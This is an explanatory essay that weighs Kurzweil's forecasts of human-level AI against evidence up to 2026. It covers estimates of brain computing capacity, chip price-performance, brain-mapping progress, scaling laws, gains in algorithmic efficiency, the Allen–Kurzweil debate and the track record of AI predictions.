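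In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI trigger in their agreement with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence now lasts until 2032 and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, whether or not anyone declares AGI.

When Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" in September, one asked whether this was a formal declaration. He replied that the term was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept. Around the same time, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, while Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way. A year earlier, a claim like Brockman's could have started a formal review and caused Microsoft to lose valuable rights. Nobody had to agree on a test by September because such a claim no longer had contractual consequences.

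## Whether computers have matched the brain's capacity

Kurzweil expected that by about 2020 a thousand dollars would buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, his cautious estimate of one human brain's capacity. At the end of 2025, a thousand dollars' worth of AI chips could perform slightly under 10<sup>14</sup>, less than a hundredth of that. But estimates of the brain's capacity vary, and by the lowest of those he started from, a thousand dollars' worth of chips matched the brain in about 2026.

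### Why the brain's speed is hard to state

To estimate the brain's computing capacity, researchers have to choose what to imitate and then count the arithmetic the imitation needs. They can't count the brain's operations directly because the brain doesn't do arithmetic on numbers in a computer's format.

The answer depends on how much detail a brain simulation keeps. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the simplest common model of a neuron, which builds up charge and fires at a threshold, takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also tracks the channels that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane, and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. For 86 billion neurons, the simple model needs around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and the detailed one up to 10<sup>17</sup> or more, not counting the connections between neurons. Simulating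 every atom is not feasible even for one neuron.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the question more manageable in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He asked how much computation would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, whether or not the machine worked like a brain. His figures are therefore amounts that would probably suffice, and a machine with a more efficient method might need much less.

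### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four approaches. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives these ranges:

| Method | Evidence | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> |
| Functional | Retina, using Moravec's figure | 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> |
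| | Retina, using neural networks | 10<sup>16</sup>–10<sup>20</sup> |
| | Visual cortex | 10<sup>13</sup>–3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Physical limits | The brain's energy supply | At most about 10<sup>19</sup>–7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons | From 10<sup>14</sup> or less to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

He gives most weight to the mechanistic method. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thinks a typical neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, this gives the range in the table. Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computation, and he thinks learning plausibly fits within the range too. Kurzweil assumed each synapse could act 200 times a second, which is one reason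 his figure for a detailed simulation was so much higher.

Moravec and Kurzweil used the functional method, in which researchers imitate one part of the brain and scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion; for example, it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

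For the visual cortex, Carlsmith started with a program that recognises objects in photographs about as well as people do on a standard test. Running it ten times a second takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, truly human-level recognition would take a hundred times as much computation and use between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, which implies 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these inputs "very made-up".

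The third method relies on Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so at body temperature it can erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. An ideal computer with the same power supply could perform at most that many operations a second, or only about 10<sup>19</sup> if it multiplied numbers the way current chips do. This is not a strict limit, because the brain might do something useful while erasing fewer bits than a computer would. But the brain doesn't seem to be nearly that efficient, since a neuron in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit each time it fires.

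Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly and did not check its figures. By one estimate, the brain moves information no faster than the V100, an Nvidia chip that performs 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. Another estimate, based on comparing the brain's traffic with that of supercomputers, is 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s or more.

Overall, he thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at under 10%. He stresses that experts have not reached a consensus.

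### The case for a higher figure

Some researchers think that a single neuron does far more than these estimates allow. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues used a large neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one neuron. Simulating every neuron in the brain with such a network would take about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. But the result shows only that a network of this size is enough, and a smaller one might do as well.

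Other critics point to the brain's chemistry. Besides sending fast signals across synapses, neurons release chemicals, such as neuropeptides, that spread among whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also take part in signalling. Carlsmith accepts that these processes matter but doubts that they add much computation. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of a neuropeptide. Glia are about as numerous as neurons and each uses only around 3% as much energy, so counting them at the same rate as neurons would at most roughly double the total. These points are a good answer to the claim that chemistry must raise the figure enormously, but they can't rule out some complicated process that nobody has measured.

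The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm's nervous system, told Carlsmith that researchers should assume the highest estimates of the brain's capacity until they know which details they can leave out. That advice is sensible for copying a brain faithfully, but it is too demanding for Kurzweil's forecast, which needed only a machine that performs as well as a brain.

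Later estimates of the brain's capacity still differ. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts it between 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 6.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses Kurzweil's 10<sup>16</sup> but warns that including the computation in a neuron's branches and slower chemical and glial signals would raise the estimate by orders of magnitude. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup>.

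Language models are some evidence for the lower figures. *Hostages* (2026) puts the largest networks at 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers that people often compare to synapses. A model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, so one with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters that writes 50 tokens a second needs roughly 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. Such models can't do everything a brain does, but they evidently don't need 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s to write competent essays and software.

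### What a thousand dollars buys

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. One chip therefore has about as much computing power as Carlsmith thinks a brain needs, but $1,000 buys only about a twenty-sixth of that power.

Newer chips deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch's average for AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 works out at nearly 9 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per dollar at 16-bit precision. The last column of the table assumes that performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, as it has since 2023.

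| Estimate for one brain | Share that $1,000 bought | Cost of the whole amount | When $1,000 would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s | 88% | $1,140 | 2026 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 9% | $11,400 | About 2032 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s | 0.9% | $114,000 | About 2038 |

These figures somewhat favor the chips because they use peak speeds that real programs rarely reach and leave out the rest of the computer. The newest chips also get their highest ratings with shorter numbers, so converting those ratings to 16 bits overstates their speed. On the other hand, Kurzweil meant a thousand dollars at 2005 prices, which is about $1,650 today. Both adjustments are far too small to close a hundredfold gap.

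Moravec's forecast was more accurate. He expected a thousand-dollar computer to reach 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in about 2030, and the chips, at least, have reached that speed a few years early.

Kurzweil's main mistake was assuming that price-performance would double about every year, and ever faster. Epoch's figure of 49% growth a year means a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering a longer period, found doubling times of 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and 2.07 for those used in machine learning. Recent progress has also been uneven. Price-performance barely improved between early 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

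The record looks better if we start from the personal computer of 2005. Computing speed rose from just over 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second to nearly 10<sup>14</sup> in 20 years. That is about 16 doublings, or one every 15 months, close to the 16 months in Kurzweil's 2024 book. But some of the increase came from switching to chips designed for AI arithmetic, a one-time gain that Kurzweil had counted separately from the trend.

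Slower growth also lengthens the delay that would result from underestimating the brain's capacity. Kurzweil thought that a thousandfold underestimate would delay the Singularity by about eight years. At Epoch's rate, a thousandfold improvement takes 17 years.

### Memory and energy

Computers compare less well with the brain on memory than on processing speed, and a processor is idle while it waits for data. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which a single modern chip can easily supply. But the simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest chips have 288 gigabytes. Scaling the report's figures up to the human brain's 86 billion neurons gives at least 1.3 petabytes of memory. Fewer than 350 chips as fast as an H100 could do the arithmetic, but holding the data would take at least 4,500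 of the 288-gigabyte chips.

This matters mainly for copying a brain. The brain has at least a hundred times as many synapses as a language model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters has adjustable numbers, and such a model fits on a small group of chips. Even so, speed alone is a poor measure of how much AI the world's chips can run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

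The brain still uses far less power than computers do. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or nearly 1,600 watts per H100. That is about 80 times the power a brain uses, and an H100 does roughly the amount of computation Carlsmith thinks a brain needs. But at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each H100 costs only about $1,400 a year, which is too little to make a machine that could do a person's job uneconomical.

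### Running a mind and training one

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was about running a mind, but the mind also has to be trained, which takes much more computation. One image-recognition program that Carlsmith mentions took 10<sup>19</sup> operations to train, a billion times the 10<sup>10</sup> it needs to classify a picture.

People have to learn too, and the same brain estimate gives a rough total for the computation this takes. The first 32 years of life last about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, which at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s comes to 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

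AI developers passed this total several years ago. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model whose training probably took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As of September 2026, the largest training run with a known estimate was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 500 human lifetimes' worth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training computation of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 used several thousand lifetimes' worth.

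The comparison depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At Kurzweil's 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, training Grok 4 took only 50 lifetimes' worth of brain computation, and at 10<sup>17</sup> it took five. At 10<sup>21</sup>, no training run has come close to one lifetime's worth.

If Carlsmith's best guess is right, people learn much more efficiently than current AI, using a five-hundredth of the computation. They also learn from far less text. *Hostages* estimates that a person meets 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> words by adulthood, while developers train large models on about 10<sup>13</sup> words or tokens, at least ten thousand times as many.

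The gap is partly misleading, because a model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no person does. A child also learns from sight, touch and other people, and starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The 10<sup>24</sup> figure includes none of this. But these points don't explain why a model needs so much more text just to become fluent in one language.

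One possible explanation is that the brain does more computation per word. Dividing computation by words gives at least 10<sup>15</sup> operations per word for a person and about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> for a model like Grok 4. This comparison is only suggestive, because most of what a brain does has nothing to do with words.

The gap also means that if somebody found a way for machines to learn as efficiently as people, existing hardware would be far more than enough to train a human-level mind. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and at full speed could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 11 minutes.

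### How much the hardware mattered

Hardware as powerful as a brain was not enough. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and nobody knew how to make it think like a person. An ordinary home computer can simulate all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, but researchers haven't produced a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

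Training still required a great deal of computing power, because it turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Most of the recent increase in that computing power came from higher spending. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, but the computation used in training runs has grown fivefold a year because companies use more chips and run them for longer. Epoch estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Kurzweil expected cheaper computing to attract more investment, but he based his date for brain-level hardware on the price of a single machine.

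The thousand-dollar threshold turned out to be mostly irrelevant. It seemed important because Moravec assumed that each machine would imitate only one person. Companies can justify spending far more, such as the roughly $35 billion that the New Carlisle data centre cost, because they can copy a trained model as often as they like and spread the cost of training it over millions of users. The slower fall in prices therefore delayed AI much less than Kurzweil's argument would imply.

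## Whether the software came from copying the brain

Most of the software did not come from copying the brain. Kurzweil expected researchers to have detailed models of every brain region by the late 2020s, and to build strong AI partly from the principles those models revealed. At the end of 2026, nobody has a faithful model of even a worm's nervous system, and the most capable AI systems are neural networks that learned mainly from text.

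### How much of the brain researchers have mapped

Copying a brain takes a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and a computer model that fits both. Making the wiring map, called a connectome, destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

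Researchers have finished this work only for very small animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brains photographed and traced, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Several complete adult maps |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Small fragments |

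In 2024 a consortium that included Sebastian Seung's laboratory at Princeton published the map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 50 million synapses. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes a simulation that another group had already built from the map. The simulated neurons follow the simple charge-and-fire model. When the group switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation activated neurons that real flies use to start feeding. The group also shuffled the strengths of the connections and found that the wiring mattered a great deal.

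This is good evidence for Kurzweil's view that a useful model can leave out most of a cell's biology. But the simulated fly has no body, and its wiring map lacks important information. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* notes that fly connectome data still don't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, so modelers must determine that some other way.

The mouse map, published in 2025, covers about 500 million synapses but only about 0.2% of the brain. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls it a functional wiring diagram because researchers recorded the neurons' activity in the living mouse before mapping their connections. Datasets that combine the two are very rare. *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex at rest, which the same institute and Japanese colleagues presented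 in November 2025. It simulated each neuron and ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the simulation can't be a copy of any particular mouse's cortex, and a cortex at rest isn't doing anything that would show intelligence.

### Why the brain plan fell behind

Kurzweil thought the tools for scanning brains were doubling in power every year. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the effective amount of data that researchers can record from neurons grew about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, which is a doubling every 2.6 years. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 130,000.

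The cost of mapping has fallen even more slowly. Tracing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map of 1986 and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, so the cost has halved roughly every five years. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that photographing a whole mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, and that human corrections would cost another $7–21 billion (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*). At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

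Researchers also lack the operating principles of each brain region, which Kurzweil could fairly say were all he needed, rather than every connection. They can't yet work out what a circuit does from its structure alone, and they don't know which details a model must include. No method can record every spike from every neuron in any animal's brain, and nobody has built the microscopic robots that Kurzweil was counting on. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, whereas Kurzweil counted on more than 50,000 neuroscientists.

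The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to reproduce the behaviour. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out. A diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain.

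Commercial language models are simulations in this sense, but they learned from the writing of millions of people. That writing turned out to be a very good source for learning to do what people do with language, though it is useless for recovering any one author's mind.

### Learning by prediction

A language model starts as a network with random connections. During training, it is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the connections to make the token that actually came next a little more probable, and repeats this trillions of times. Grammar, facts and some reasoning all help to predict text, so the network learns them without anyone writing them as rules.

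Developers measure the result by the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better prediction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation. A common form of this scaling law is:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

Here *C* is the computation used in training, and *A* and α are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.9 for *E*. At that loss, a perfect predictor would typically give the correct token a probability of about 15%.

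The rest of the loss is avoidable, and the law predicts how quickly it shrinks as computation increases. If α is 0.15, ten times as much computation removes about 30% of it, and each halving requires about 100 times as much computation. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, which gave companies the confidence to spend enormous sums on training runs that nobody had tried before.

We can't tell from a lower loss which abilities a model will have. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each of six kinds of test, they estimated the best score that models reach with a given amount of initial training and checked whether later models fitted the same curve. On four of the six, later models fitted the curve with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning,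 they kept scoring above it.

The likely reason is that developers had also begun training models with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can mark the work. The model no longer depends entirely on examples of human reasoning, since it can find its own methods and learn from the ones that succeed. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known language model to rely heavily on this method.

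### Where the gains in efficiency came from

Developers also learned to get more out of each unit of computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates, which come to the following when converted to yearly rates:

| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
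| Training of image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Running a language model, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two to six times a year for training. Other estimates are much higher, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites figures from 3 to 60 times a year. Even the middle estimates are well above the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in AI chip performance per dollar.

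An estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues implied that language models needed 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. To find out which ideas produced these gains, Gundlach and colleagues later trained small networks, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much extra computation the network then needed. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

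The missing gains seem to come mainly from two changes whose value grows with scale. The first was the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, to the Transformer, introduced by Google researchers in 2017, which can compare all the tokens in a passage at once. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The second was a correction to Kaplan's advice on how to divide training computation between model size and amount of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers should increase both in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan had favoured larger models with relatively less text.

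Gundlach and colleagues project these results to the training runs of 2023 and can account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better balance a factor of 3.7, and everything else only about 2.6. Their largest network had 29 million adjustable numbers and leading models have hundreds of billions or more, so the projection is a long one. But if it's roughly right, much of what looks like steady progress in software came from running two ideas on ever larger computers.

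*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares released models and reaches a compatible conclusion. It attributes advances in the best models mainly to training computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in the paper's data. Better methods mattered most below that level, where they greatly reduced the computation needed to reach existing abilities.

### What came from neuroscience

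The basic unit of these networks came from the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron in 1943, and artificial networks still use a version of it. The design of the networks that later made computers good at recognising images came partly from studies of the visual cortex, where cells respond to simple features in small patches of the scene. Reinforcement learning drew on psychologists' work with animals, and a learning rule that computer scientists developed for it in the 1980s later helped neuroscientists explain how dopamine neurons signal unexpected rewards.

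These ideas are old and general, and none of them depended on the detailed models of brain regions that Kurzweil was waiting for. The Transformer's central operation, called attention, is matrix arithmetic that engineers designed for translation, not a model of human attention. The usual training method works backwards through the network to find out how much each connection contributed to an error, and it has no confirmed counterpart in the brain.

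Kurzweil was right that AI would get most of its education from what people had put online, and that only one system would have to learn each skill. His 2005 book includes an early example of the approach that worked. Franz Josef Och, then at the University of Southern California, could produce a translation system for a new pair of languages within days by giving a program millions of words of translated text. The program learned its own statistical rules and won a US government competition against systems that linguists had written by hand. Kurzweil reported this as progress in narrow AI, and still expected the largest new insights to come from the brain.

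### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft and founder of the Allen Institute, thought software would be the obstacle. In October 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that running today's software faster would not make it intelligent.

According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that the software for human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely by 2045. They argued that duplicating a brain would still require understanding it, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reproduces their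 analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight.

They expected understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories must be. Breakthroughs also arrive irregularly. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity".

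Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read his book. Allen had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics. Kurzweil answered that thermodynamics also reliably predicts the behavior of a gas, even though its individual molecules are unpredictable. In the same way, he said, nobody can say which project will succeed, but the overall trend in computing has been very regular. Allen had also said that such laws "work until they don't", and Kurzweil repeated his point that the trend outlasts any single technology.

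Kurzweil's main answer to the complexity brake was an argument about the genome from his 2005 book. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes a version in which he argues that a brain whose circuits were all different would need hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information. Because the genome holds far less, he concludes that most of the brain's complexity must come from repetition and learning.

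This argument only half succeeds. A short design can be very hard to find, just as a password of twenty random characters is short but nobody can guess it. Kurzweil was right, though, that a compact design can produce an extremely complicated mind-like system if it learns from enough data. The code that defines and trains a language model is small compared with the result. A trained network with 10<sup>12</sup> adjustable numbers at two bytes each fills two terabytes, and almost all of that comes from the data.

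AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves offered no measurements of progress in either field, which made their claim hard to judge. Fifteen years later, some measurements exist. Neuroscience moved much more slowly than Kurzweil expected, and work on the fly shows that even a complete wiring diagram leaves basic questions unanswered. Allen and Greaves were closer to the truth than Kurzweil about the brain itself.

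They were wrong that AI had to wait for neuroscience. Developers had no scientific account of how people write software or prove famous theorems, but they built systems that do both, and they don't fully understand how those systems do it. According to the blog post that reprinted the exchange, taking a simple model of neurons and vastly expanding it was a dead end that would waste billions of dollars. Roughly that approach worked, with artificial neurons even cruder than the ones discussed in the post.

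Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, came closest at the time by arguing that people can build a model of something they don't understand. But he expected brain scanning to make this possible, and instead text and a training program did. Kurzweil remarked in his reply that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. He treated this as a reason to expect even faster progress once the insight arrived, but the observation turned out to matter more than the plan he used it to support.

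Allen and Greaves could still be partly right. Most AI researchers doubted in 2025 that scaling alone would be enough. If they are right, and if current systems can't learn on the job as people do, closing the remaining gap may require a new idea. That idea could come from studying the brain, though nothing so far suggests that it has to.

### AI that works on AI

AI systems now write much of the code at the leading laboratories, so progress in software depends partly on the software itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that this feedback could be fast because developers can use a better training method in their next training run, and because finding such methods is ordinary research and engineering that AI might automate relatively early. This is a clear example of the law of accelerating returns, and it doesn't require new chip factories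 or brain scanners.

Some direct evidence of the loop already exists. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test programs, had sped up a key calculation used to train its Gemini models by 23%. This cut total training time by only 1%, because the calculation was just one part of the work. OpenAI's agents also do some of the company's research tasks without help, though with very uneven results.

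People's impressions of how much AI helps them are less reliable. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards the programmers believed the tools had saved them about 20% of their time, but they had taken 19% longer with them. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which researchers estimate their own speed-up.

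The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure. If writing code takes 40% of the time on a research project, and choosing, running and interpreting experiments takes the other 60%, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would make the project only 1.7 times as fast. Larger gains require AI to do the other work too, including the parts that depend on judgement, and in METR's tests in November, models were only beginning to be useful at designing new evaluations.

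It is also unclear how much extra research effort it takes to speed up progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth of about 23% a year in research and engineering staff across the sector, and roughly 140% a year in headcount at AI laboratories since ChatGPT's release in 2022. If the laboratories needed much of that hiring just to keep efficiency improving at its usual rate, the complexity brake would apply to AI research instead of neuroscience, and AI would have to contribute a great deal of work before progress accelerated at all.

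A shortage of computers could limit automated researchers even if they had plenty of good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2017's training runs, but only about eight times as efficient at the smallest scale they compared. A million AI researchers testing ideas on tiny networks could easily overlook the next improvement whose benefit grows with scale, or see only a tenth of its value.

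## How the forecasts of the date have fared

Since 1999, Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI for 2029, and nobody can score that forecast for another three years. But people have scored many of his other predictions, along with those of AI researchers, forecasting panels and company leaders. Kurzweil's longer-range predictions did badly when outsiders judged them. Over the last two years, though, almost everyone else underestimated how fast AI would improve.

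### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described what life would be like in 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies predictions about AI, later asked volunteers to check both descriptions. The volunteers judged about half of the predictions for 2009 correct, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for ten-year forecasts. In *Call for volunteers assessing Kurzweil 2019*, he wrote that this was much worse than Kurzweil's own evaluation. Kurzweil had marked 86% of them correct.

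For the second round, Armstrong divided the 2019 predictions into 105 statements, which the volunteers rated as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Thirty-four people returned about 3,100 ratings in total, and 24 of them rated every statement. Armstrong, writing in spring 2020, asked them to judge the world of 2019 because current conditions might be temporary. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that these predictions did considerably worse than those for 2009, and that more than half were strongly wrong.

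The scores depend partly on how strict the judge is. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post about the 2009 results, pointed out that only charitable readers will call a vague prediction basically true. Kurzweil also tended to put several claims into one prediction. If a prediction has three independent parts and each has a 70% chance of being right, the whole prediction has only a 34% chance. One reader who required every part to be right scored Kurzweil at 10–20%, while Armstrong had scored him above 50%.

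Armstrong had wondered whether a longer period would make Kurzweil's forecasts more accurate, by giving trends time to overcome short-term noise, or less accurate, by allowing more things to go wrong. It seems to have made them less accurate, which is a problem for a method that relies on long trends. The problem may be worse for 2029, which is even further from 1999 than 2019 was.

Many of the predictions, though, were about what people would buy and use, which has little to do with how capable AI would become. The prediction closest to the strong AI forecast was that by 2019 a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, would match the brain by performing 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. At the prices Epoch AI found for late 2025, the same sum, adjusted for inflation, bought about a thirtieth of that computing power. But Kurzweil correctly predicted that neural networks would be in wide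 use by 2019.

In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of several futurists, including Kurzweil. Luu recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that they were generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning. The reasoning matters here because Kurzweil could still be right about 2029 even though his route to it, through models of the brain, has not worked out. He would then deserve some credit for the date, but the correct date would be weak evidence for his method.

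### Nanotechnology by 2025

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, a few years before strong AI. At the end of 2026, nobody has built an assembler that makes products molecule by molecule, so this forecast was clearly wrong.

It weakened the strong AI forecast less than he might have expected in 2005, because developers got the software without the brain-scanning robots he was counting on.

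The miss casts more doubt on what he expected to follow. In a question-and-answer page published with the book, Kurzweil described intelligent nanorobots throughout people's bodies and brains, which would greatly extend life and let people merge with their technology. Cheaper computing helps engineers design such robots, but they still have to build and test them. Twenty years of cheaper computing has not been enough to produce the robots, which is a good reason to doubt his dates for the merger even if AI reaches human level on time.

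Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045. His standard for human-level AI has risen since 2005, so keeping the 2029 date has made that forecast bolder.

### Always a few decades away

Earlier pioneers of AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for a computer to beat the champion in a match. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that within a generation people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. Moravec's forecasts about hardware were good, but his forecasts about robots were worse. In 1999 he expected human-sized robots to be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the garbage by 2010.

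In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', and predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates had not yet passed. These findings are the best evidence for the old complaint that human-level AI is always a few decades away. Twenty years is convenient for a forecaster because the prediction sounds important but won't be checked soon.

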